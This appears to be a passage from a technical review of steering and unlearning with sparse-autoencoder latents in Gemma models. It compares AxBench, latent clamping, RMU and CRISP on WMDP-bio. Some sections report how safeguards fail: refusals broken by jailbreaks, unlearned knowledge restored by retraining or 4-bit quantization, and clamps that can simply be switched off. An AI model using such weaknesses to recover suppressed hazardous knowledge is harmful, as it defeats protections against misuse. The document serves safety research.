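| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
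| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen by examples | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small transformation of its activations. Difference-in-means computes a steering vector by contrasting responses that contain the concept with ordinary ones. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to detect the concept and, when added, to make the example responses more likely.

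The SAE's average score of 0.165 is very low. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three of its ratings are 1, so at most about one answer in six scored above zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, so at least 44.7 per cent of its answers scored above zero, even if all of those got the maximum of 2.

ReFT-r1 steers the same way the SAE method does, by adding a multiple of one fixed direction at one layer, but it scores more than three times as high. The SAE method's shortfall must therefore come mainly from the directions it used. The linear probe's results, like those of the latents chosen from examples, show that good detection doesn't ensure good steering, since the probe is among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering.

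Difference-in-means scored higher than the SAE on 58.7 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half, which is a modest lead for a method that had 144 labelled examples. For every method that adds a vector, raising the strength steadily reduced relevance to the instruction. The concept score roughly kept rising with strength in the later layers, but rose and then fell in the earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried clamping latents instead of adding to them. Clamping scored lower than addition on every layer tested, with about 0.06 on both 2B layers and 0.126 and 0.120 on the 9B layers. If clamping limited runaway repetition, the benefit was too small to show up in the scores.

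### What the AxBench labels and dictionaries leave open

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results at least partly to the labels. A bad label harms the SAE far more than the other methods, because the judge checks for the concept in the label. Prompting, finetuning and difference-in-means all target that concept, while the SAE raises a latent that may represent something else. If a latent for the word "primary" were labeled "education", raising it could have exactly the effect expected from the latent and still score zero.

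Choosing latents from examples should have fixed mislabelled concepts, but it didn't raise the score. This method also picks latents for how well they detect a concept, so each dictionary may still have held a latent that would have produced the concept. AxBench shows that two common ways of choosing latents work badly, but it is weaker evidence about how well the best available latent for each concept would work.

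Wu and colleagues had to use the base model's SAEs for the 2B chat model, which may also have lowered its scores. This mismatch probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, because the SAEs did about equally badly on the 9B chat model, which has its own SAEs at both layers.

### Filtering AxBench by output score

Arad and colleagues reran the 9B part of AxBench and discarded latents with low output scores. Their averages rose with the threshold, though not smoothly:

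| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe a two- to threefold improvement, which would put SAEs close to LoRA at layer 20 and above ReFT-r1 at layer 31. That figure compares their filtered scores with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but their own unfiltered scores were already much higher. Compared with their unfiltered scores, filtering multiplies the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the apparent improvement at layer 31 came from rerunning the test.

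Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because a language model makes an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in place of GPT-4o mini. Their way of averaging must have helped too. They averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers and only then took the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result than scoring each answer first. Suppose every answer is fluent, one is entirely about the concept and ignores the instruction, and four follow the instruction without mentioning the concept:

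| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the four others | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.83 |

No single answer succeeds, so scoring each answer separately gives 0. Averaging the ratings before scoring gives 0.83, which is higher than the filtered SAEs' score at either layer.

The filter also removes concepts, so the SAE averages cover only those whose latents passed, while the figures for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. Arad and colleagues didn't recompute those figures for the smaller set. Concepts with high-scoring latents may be easier for every method, particularly if they correspond to single words. However, their edit passes on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, which probably lowered the SAE scores somewhat. Their results are still good evidence that selecting latents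 by output score helps, but much weaker evidence about how SAEs compare with the other methods.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with ones supplied by people. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers took posts from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and searched for latents in 9B that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest.

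For each latent they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. They predicted the tag whenever that share exceeded a cutoff, and chose the cutoff from 5 to 95 per cent that worked best. They scored the predictions with a modified F1:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{1 - \pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. The weight $w$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This favours latents that are active through much of a post, and only in posts about the topic.

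They then kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped latents with an output score below 0.001, and took the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They did most of the tuning by hand, on layer 32 and seven of the forums. They did not tune on layer 17, so its results are a fair test of whether the method generalizes.

On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, where it reached roughly 0.6 on the 9B model. Prompting with the same tags still did better overall. Steering was rated nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, so it fell short mainly on answering the question and writing fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and note that the chat model was trained to respond to prompts.

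As a control in the same experiment, they also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's low ones, so neither their clamping nor their range of strengths explains the improvement. The selected latents still did better than the random ones when given their old Neuronpedia labels, so better labels account for only part of the gain. The rest comes from having picked latents that steer well.

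Removing the output-score filter made little difference. This is consistent with Arad and colleagues, whose table shows only modest gains at the threshold used here, 0.001. Layer 17 is also in the first half of the model, where output scores tend to be near zero. Good steering there suggests that a latent can influence a text's topic without strongly promoting its own tokens at the next step.

The judge may have scored some of these texts too low. When a latent matched to the tag "spain" was raised, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and when one matched to "cavalry" was raised, it mentioned a horse. The judge gave both answers zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate texts. The students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

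### Whether the comparison is like for like

AxBench fixes its 500 concepts first and then uses whatever latent the dictionary has for each. Jørgensen and Hansen start with a large pool of latents and tags and keep the 50 pairs that match best. Both results could be true of the same dictionary. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of its 1,000 latents have a steering score of 0.6 and the other 950 score 0.14. A random sample would average about 0.16, close to the AxBench result, while the 50 latents chosen by a perfect search would average 0.6.

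The two experiments are therefore relevant to different users. AxBench is closer to the situation of someone who has a specific concept in mind, such as flattery, except that it takes its concepts from the SAE's own labels, so each has at least a latent labeled with it. Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment is closer to the situation of someone exploring a dictionary to learn what its latents do. It shows that some latents cause what they detect, but not that any concept a user chooses will have such a latent.

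The LoRA comparison has a more specific weakness, which is that the two methods were scored on different concepts. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts, which have long and sometimes vague labels, while the SAE's comes from short tags like "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the tags, but they did test prompting on them. Prompting scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, possibly because the model interprets simple labels more accurately. If so, LoRA might have scored higher with them too. Prompting is the only other method that was tested on the same concepts as the SAE, and it scored higher than the SAE.

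Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate steering strength for every concept and scaling it by the latent's largest activation. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for every latent, and they present their own strength for each latent as an improvement. Going by Wu and colleagues' description, tuning strengths individually can't explain the difference between the two results. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for choosing strengths, with 20 instructions per latent instead of ten and repeated splits into tuning and test sets, so their strengths were probably somewhat closer to the best.

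### Does a lower L0 help steering?

Jørgensen and Hansen used very sparse dictionaries, with about ten latents active per token out of 131,000. These were base-model dictionaries, because Gemma Scope has no chat ones at layers 17 and 32. They chose sparse dictionaries partly because of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), by Wang, Hu and colleagues, which they say found some correlation between how interpretable latents are and how useful they are for steering, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. AxBench relied on Neuronpedia's labels, which cover dictionaries with a higher L0, and this might have put SAEs at a disadvantage in its results.

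Jørgensen and Hansen repeated their experiment with denser dictionaries and the scores hardly changed, so they conclude that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering. Both findings can hold, because one is a correlation between two properties of latents and the other is the average success of latents that had already passed a strict selection. A denser dictionary could contain more useless latents and still have 50 good ones.

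The selected latents steered well even though the L0 was about ten, far below the 200 or so that measurements in *Sparse but Wrong* suggest is best for 2B. The paper suggests that a low L0 mixes concepts into each latent and so spoils steering, but selection may have removed the badly mixed latents. Absorption should also matter less for steering, since it leaves the decoder directions mostly intact. When someone chooses a dictionary for steering, its L0 seems less important than how carefully they pick the latent.

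### Steering with many latents

If a dictionary splits a concept among several latents, raising one of them uses only part of the available signal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that combine many latents into one steering vector. These methods run two contrasting sets of texts through the SAE, rank the latents by how much their activity differs, and add up the directions of the top $k$, each weighted by its average strength. The result resembles a contrast vector with the less relevant latents removed. Lieberum and colleagues proposed this kind of filtering as one use of Gemma Scope.

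On the 2B base model, success rose quickly as $k$ increased and then levelled off or fell, and no method improved steadily up to 1,500 latents. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random draws beat the ordinary top 100, but a few might do so by luck, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking is poor. They also compared each latent's direction with that of a linear probe for the concept. Similarity fell quickly with rank, but several low-ranked latents matched the probe closely, as expected if they were fragments of a split concept.

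Their remedy adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, and scales each added latent down according to its similarity. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with four ranking methods and three tasks: making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and controlling which source of knowledge the model relies on when sources conflict. All twelve scores rose, but ten of the gains were under 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.2 points, from 71.3 to 75.5 per cent on the toxicity task.

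The comparison with a plain contrast vector is more encouraging for SAEs than the AxBench result. Even without the added neighbours, all four methods beat the contrast vector on sentiment (44 to 50 per cent against 42) and slightly on toxicity, but did slightly worse on knowledge conflicts. Like the contrast vector, they had labelled examples to work from, which they used to choose latents, and they could combine many latents instead of depending on one. Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods with prompting.

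### Using an SAE to measure what a steering vector does

An SAE can also help with steering if nobody adds its latents to the model at all. Chalnev and colleagues use one as a measuring instrument. They steer the 2B base model at layer 12, collect 896 texts of 32 tokens, and run those texts through the *unsteered* model with the SAE attached. Averaging each latent's strength and subtracting its average on ordinary texts gives a vector of effects:

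$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f]$$

Each of its 16,384 entries gives the change in one latent's average strength. For the latent active on months, most of the largest entries belong to latents for digits and years. The largest entry belongs to a latent that is active on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning, so the list still needs some interpretation.

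Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that feeding a steering vector directly into the SAE gives a misleading set of latents. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the encoder's constants dominate the scores. For a vector meant to make a model more willing to accept correction, the five strongest latents were nearly the same as for a vector of zeros. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share some large components, which cancel when a contrast vector subtracts one average from another, so the SAE still receives an input unlike its training data. Chalnev and colleagues avoid this by applying their SAE only to ordinary activations.

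They then turned the measurements into a way of designing vectors. They took 50,000 decoder directions from the 65K dictionary for the same layer and measured the effects of steering with each. Some directions disturb the model much more than others, so they set each strength to raise the model's loss by 0.5. From these data they fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of any steering vector $x$ of length 1:

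$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

The predicted effect on latent $j$ is the dot product of $x$ with column $M_j$, plus a constant. It is largest when $x$ points along $M_j$, so their vector for that latent is

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

rescaled to length 1. The second term counteracts the changes in $b$, which tend to occur whatever the direction of steering.

The first term doesn't explicitly penalize effects on other latents, but Chalnev and colleagues argue that their way of setting the strengths does so indirectly. A direction that disturbs many things reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on the target is small and it contributes little to $M_j$. Solving directly for a vector that changes only latent $j$ worked much worse, with an average of 0.12 on 2B compared with 0.36.

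These averages cover nine topics. The model continued "I think", and GPT-4o mini rated the texts for topic and coherence. Each method's score is the product of the two ratings, both scaled from 0 to 1, at its best strength.

| | Contrast vector | SAE latent | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, average of nine topics | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| 2B, weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| 2B, London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
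| 2B, Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| 9B, average of nine topics | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

On 2B, the targeted vector scored highest on seven of the nine topics. On 9B, the targeted vector and the contrast vector each beat the other on four topics and tied on the ninth. The targeted vector had a higher average there, mostly because of its scores on weddings, London and praise. As on AxBench, adding a single latent's direction did worse on average than adding a contrast vector.

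Some of the targeted vector's advantage may come from how the judge rates coherence. At moderate strengths, the vector raised the coherence rating from the unsteered model's 0.64 to about 0.71. Steering with the second term alone had the same effect, but it also put a proper noun in almost every text, and Chalnev and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may rate such texts as more coherent. The vectors can also have side effects. At very high strengths, the London vector produced almost nothing but text about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

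The method takes far more preparation than a contrast vector. Fitting the formula for one layer takes about 45 million short texts if each of the 50,000 directions needs 896, as in the first experiment. The same formula then works for every latent in the dictionary. The method also depends on the dictionary having a latent for the topic. The 9B dictionary had none for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues combined latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. They tested only base models and did not compare their vectors with prompting.

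## Suppressing hazardous knowledge by clamping

Several groups have tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Gemma models by clamping latents to negative values. Most of the disagreement between them comes from how they measured success. Steering toward a concept succeeds when the concept appears in the text, but suppression is harder to judge because a model that stops answering correctly may still contain the knowledge but be unable to use it.

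### The WMDP-bio questions

Machine unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get past a refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that a model without hazardous knowledge would be safer, because even a successful jailbreak could not extract it.

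Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 questions. Publishing dangerous details would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or is part of the hazardous material. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

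After perfect unlearning, a model would score about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, and would do as well as before on everything else. Researchers usually check its other abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Models can get some WMDP-bio questions right without knowing the biology. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42 per cent of the questions, and that "All of the above" is usually right when it appears. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the questions that a model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. The chat version of the original Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2, scored 44.0 per cent on the full set but met this stricter standard on only 172 questions. On 39 of those, it still chose the right option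 in every ordering after the researchers deleted the question from the prompt, so the filter does not exclude questions that the model can answer from the options alone.

### RMU, the finetuning baseline

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from the same group as the benchmark. It finetunes the model's weights on two collections of text: a forget set about the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. The training picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and minimizes

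$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0$ is the activation of the original model on the same token. The first term pushes every activation on hazardous text toward the same meaningless vector of length $c$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

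On the older Gemma 2B, RMU finetuning greatly reduced the number of WMDP-bio questions the model answered correctly, without affecting its performance on unrelated MMLU questions. The finetuned model chose option A on 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent before, so it was not guessing evenly among the options. Farrell and colleagues object that such finetuning is opaque, and that it is hard to tell whether it has removed a capability or superficially hidden it. A researcher who suppresses SAE latents can at least check what each one responds to.

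### Choosing latents with a forget set and a retain set

Their forget set was the benchmark's collection of text related to biological weapons, and their retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran both sets through the SAE and recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active. They discarded any latent whose share on the retain set exceeded a limit such as 1 per cent, then ranked the rest by their share on the forget set and took the top few.

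Suppose one latent is active on 40 per cent of the forget tokens and 38 per cent of the retain tokens, and another is active on 12 per cent of the forget tokens and 0.3 per cent of the retain tokens. The first probably tracks grammar or punctuation, and the limit removes it. The second is kept, but it may respond to biology in general. Few Wikipedia articles are about microbiology, so this comparison can't distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology.

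The edit is the conditional clamp described earlier, with a fixed negative value. The researchers also tried multiplying each latent's strength by a negative constant, which produced about as much unlearning but more side effects.

### One latent in the older Gemma 2B

Their first study used the older Gemma 2B chat model and an SAE they had trained themselves on layer 9 of 18, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 20. The study did not use Gemma Scope.

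Latent 9,163 responds to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. Its activation peaked at 10.88 on WMDP-bio text and 2.6 on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Farrell and colleagues clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. In that question, the latent was active mainly on the correct option, A.

| Clamp value | What the model answered |
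|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |
| Beyond −20 | still C, while the loss on ordinary text grows by orders of magnitude |

Clamping to values as low as −20 added very little loss on ordinary text, and the model's MMLU answers did not get worse until the clamp went below −30. The added loss was small in absolute terms even with the strongest clamps.

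Ablating the latent did not change the model's answer, which changed only when the latent was set to a strongly negative value. A likely reason is that other latents and the error term also carry information about adaptation, and a negative value counteracts what they add along the same direction. But latents are never negative during SAE training, so the model may instead be responding to an unfamiliar activation.

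The model was also very confident in its new answer, whereas a model that had only lost the relevant fact should have been unsure. When the researchers reordered the options, the clamp made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. Guessing would give about 18 failures, so 19 is consistent with lost knowledge, but the model's near-certainty in the wrong answer is not. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying information from replacing it with something false, and say it is unclear which is easier or preferable.

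They repeated the edit with other latents that were active on the same question. Some edits had no effect, and others changed the answer but had large side effects elsewhere. Only editing latents related to biology made the model unlearn much with few side effects.

### Ten to fifty latents in Gemma 2 2B

The second study moved to the Gemma 2 2B chat model and a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on layer 3 of the base model, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 59. The researchers clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 latents at several negative values and compared the results with RMU models trained at different settings.

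Clamping could lower WMDP-bio accuracy about as far as RMU did. For the same amount of unlearning, however, it hurt performance more on 300 MMLU questions about American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Clamping added less loss than RMU on OpenWebText. Clamping 10 latents added less loss there than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of latents made no clear difference on MMLU.

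The two side-effect measures probably disagree because clamping affects few tokens of ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues chose latents that are rarely active on such text, so an average over 50,000 tokens of web text barely changes. But a multiple-choice answer can change if a latent is wrongly active on one important word. RMU alters the weights, so it can slightly affect every token.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) later compared the two methods quantitatively in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, using the same chat model and a denser layer-3 dictionary. For each method, they searched for the settings that gave the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy while preserving at least 99 per cent of MMLU accuracy. On the 522 WMDP-bio questions that pass the 24-ordering test for this model, Farrell's clamp reduced accuracy to 59.2 per cent and RMU reduced it to 50.0. Both scores are well above the 25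 per cent expected from guessing, so under a strict limit on side effects, both methods left much of the measured knowledge usable.

### Random directions as a control

A conditional clamp might work because of the decoder directions it uses, or because a large change to the activations disrupts the model whenever the hazardous subject comes up. If the second explanation is right, any direction should work.

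To test this, Farrell and colleagues still intervened whenever a selected latent was active, but they clamped a random one in its place, which changed the direction of the edit. On Gemma 2 2B chat, this substantially reduced unlearning and raised the loss on ordinary text, so the specific directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well for unlearning as the original ones.

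The second result casts doubt on any claim that clamping removes a concept, because the SAE there seems to have acted as a detector that added noise when the concept appeared. It is unclear why the models differed. The experiments also used different layers and different ways of choosing latents, and the older model's SAE was trained on only 120 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for the Gemma Scope SAE.

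RMU may partly work in the same way. Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of an RMU model's lost knowledge by removing a single direction from its activations. They suggest that RMU teaches the model to detect harmful prompts and then overwrite its own activations with a large vector.

### The two clamps in *Don't Forget It!*

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about clamping in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They used the 2B base model and the default layer-7 dictionary of 16,384 latents. Their retain set contained harmless biology instead of Wikipedia articles, which should better isolate the hazardous knowledge.

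Their first method, Clamp Prime, is Farrell's clamp with the trigger raised slightly above zero, because they found that latents were rarely exactly zero. That finding is hard to reconcile with JumpReLU, which already sets small values to zero, so raising the trigger slightly should make almost no difference. The paper also lists the edits in its best Clamp Prime model as ordinary clamps, triggered by any value above zero. The method's results therefore probably come from its choice of latents, layer and strength. The best version clamped five latents, with labels such as "references to viral RNA and its properties", to −300.

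The second method, Refusal Clamp, monitors ten latents. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different latent, number 15,864, to −500. Neuronpedia's automatic label associates that latent with refusal. If the label is right, a large negative value should push the model away from refusing, and a base model has not been trained to refuse anyway. The edit may instead work by disrupting the model whenever one of the ten latents exceeds the threshold.

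Both clamps are also very large. If activations at layer 7 are about as long as those at layer 12, the Refusal Clamp adds a vector more than three times as long as the activation itself, and after normalization the next layer receives the rest of the activation at less than 30 per cent of its usual strength.

### How the combined score favours the clamps

Khoriaty and colleagues ranked the methods by a single number. They first compute how much of the model's above-chance accuracy survives:

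$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25}\right)$$

with the numerator held at or just above zero. They then combine the result for MMLU with the result for WMDP-bio:

$$\text{Alignment} = R_{\text{MMLU}} \times (1 - R_{\text{WMDP-bio}})$$

An unmodified model scores 0 because it has forgotten nothing. A model that guesses on everything also scores 0. The maximum score of 1 requires complete forgetting with no loss elsewhere. The table gives their best result for each method.

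| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MMLU retained ($R$) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.586 | 0.571 | 1 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 | 1 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.2985 | 0.552 | 0.931 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.2718 | 0.535 | 0.880 | 0.823 |

The Refusal Clamp scores 0.016 higher than RMU, although it loses 12 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and RMU loses none. The formula lets extra forgetting offset a loss of general knowledge, even when that forgetting removes only the last few points of accuracy above chance. The lead is also too small to mean much. It would have disappeared if the clamped model's WMDP-bio accuracy had been 0.6 percentage points higher, and the sampling error with 1,273 questions is about 1.2 points.

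If we ignore the combined score, these results resemble Farrell's. The clamps match or slightly exceed RMU at forgetting but lower MMLU scores more. A user who would accept a 12 per cent loss might prefer the Refusal Clamp, but one who wants to keep the model's general abilities would choose RMU.

Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge a further bias in the comparison. They trained RMU with Wikipedia articles as its retain set but chose the clamped latents using harmless biology. Because RMU was not trained to preserve ordinary biology, they expect the difference to inflate the clamps' results on subjects that touch on it, such as human ageing. The other MMLU subjects in their average were history, geography and computer science. Several of the clamped latents respond to the coronavirus pandemic or to infections in general, but these scores give little indication of how well the edited model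 would answer an ordinary health question.

### Deciding from the whole prompt

Clamping token by token can damage the model's answer to a harmless question that contains one suspicious word. Muhamed and colleagues instead compute the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one selected latent is active. They set a cutoff at the 95th percentile of that share on ordinary text. If a prompt exceeds the cutoff, the method clamps every selected latent to a large negative value on every token, including tokens where the latent was inactive. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

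This reduced accuracy on the 522 questions to 29.6 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for RMU, while preserving at least 99 per cent of MMLU accuracy. When the researchers clamped the same latents token by token instead, strengths above 100 also removed the hazardous answers but lowered MMLU accuracy. Much of Farrell's poor trade-off therefore seems to come from when the clamp acts. Muhamed and colleagues also improved the selection of latents by ranking them by their average squared activation on the two sets. At equal clamp strengths, this lowered WMDP-bio accuracy by a further 8 per cent on average.

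But their MMLU questions came from history, computer science, geography and human ageing. For a similar test on hazardous cybersecurity, they replaced computer science with biology. In both cases they left out the subject closest to the one they wanted to suppress, so a method that blocked *all* biology, or all computing, could have scored almost perfectly. This is a serious possibility, because in another experiment they simply searched Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology", clamped 20 of the matching latents, and still beat RMU.

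### Whether the knowledge is gone

Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp and get the original answers, as Farrell et al. and Khoriaty et al. both point out. Clamping could still be useful for a model that people can reach only through a company's servers.

Even with the clamp running, the evidence suggests that it disrupts the model more than it cleanly removes knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that would make their edited Refusal Clamp model answer one WMDP-bio question correctly. Both this model and the RMU model kept producing gibberish, whereas a model that merely lacked a fact could still write a fluent wrong answer or say that it didn't know. The researchers caution that their attack was weak, since others had broken established unlearning methods with more computing power.

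Finetuned models are not clearly better in this respect. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that targeted retraining can often restore unlearned knowledge and that much of it may remain in the weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model's weights to 4 bits, a routine way to save memory. If rounding the weights can restore the knowledge, the weights must still have contained it. Clamping's main disadvantage compared with RMU is therefore that it is easier to switch off.

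### Training the weights to keep latents quiet

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma Scope latents to guide finetuning, so the finished model needs no clamp. It selects latents that are active more often and more strongly on a forget set than on harmless biology. It then finetunes the model with LoRA, penalizing those latents' activation on the forget set while keeping the model's activations on harmless text close to the original. Another loss term protects fluent writing about related subjects.

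Unlike the clamping studies, theirs tested high-school and college biology directly. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, with accuracies in per cent and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2:

| | WMDP-bio | Harmless biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

RMU removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than CRISP, but it lowered the model's score on harmless biology by 6.5 points, while CRISP lowered it by less than one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports the same weakness on a newer model, Gemma 4. The paper proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parts of a model, but both this method and RMU reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects to about 60 per cent.

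CRISP uses finetuning to push its latents toward zero, although setting a single latent to zero had no effect in Farrell's study. The two results needn't conflict, because finetuning can lower a latent's activation by changing anything that feeds into it, across several layers, and so may remove much that ablation leaves in place. Ashuach and colleagues don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, and they leave resistance to extraction attacks for future work.

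Neuronpedia labels one of their chosen latents as relating to flowers, but it is also active on text about viruses. It labels another as relating to financial crises, but that latent is active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Someone choosing latents by label would have missed both, and suppressing them may affect the model's writing about flowers and banks.

### Using latents only as a detector

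Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a small classifier on SAE latents to recognize when a reply is entering the forbidden subject, and replace the reply with "I don't know" rather than trying to remove the knowledge. They tested this on the Gemma 3 1B chat model with their own SAEs, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

The new method lowered accuracy from 32.2 per cent to zero, and RMU lowered it to 25.7. RMU's score is already close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, while a model that answers "I don't know" scores zero, so the gap does not show that the new method removes more knowledge. The better comparison is accuracy on MMLU, which fell by 1.4 points with the detector and 2.5 with RMU.

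The detector relies on individual latents, so its mistakes were easy to trace. Some of the latents behind its false alarms responded to the style of an answer instead of its subject. One was active on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set, and it helped block harmless answers that began the same way. Choosing latents by comparing a forget set with a retain set carries the same risk, since any difference in style between the two can be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

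## Editing latents to test what the model relies on

Researchers also edit latents to find out how a model produces its existing behaviour. A latent that is active whenever Gemma 2 declines to answer a question might cause the refusal, or it might only accompany the cause. If a researcher edits the latent without changing the prompt or the weights, and the model starts answering, the edit must have caused the difference, though the effect may not involve the concept named in the latent's label.

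### What raising and ablating can each show

Raising a latent's activation tests whether later layers respond to its direction. It doesn't show that the model uses the latent on ordinary text, because a large increase may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model rarely uses otherwise. Ablation is a better test of whether the model uses the latent, since it removes only the activation the latent already had on the prompt. If the behaviour weakens, the model was probably relying on the latent.

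Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also measure effects by copying a latent's strength from another prompt. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and give the latent in one run the strength it had in the other. If $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", the effect of latent $i$ is

$$m\big(x \text{ with } f_i \text{ copied from the other prompt}\big) - m(x)$$

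A copied strength occurs on real text, unlike a clamped strength of −20, but it may still be unusual in combination with the other latents' strengths.

### Random latents, matched strength and unrelated prompts

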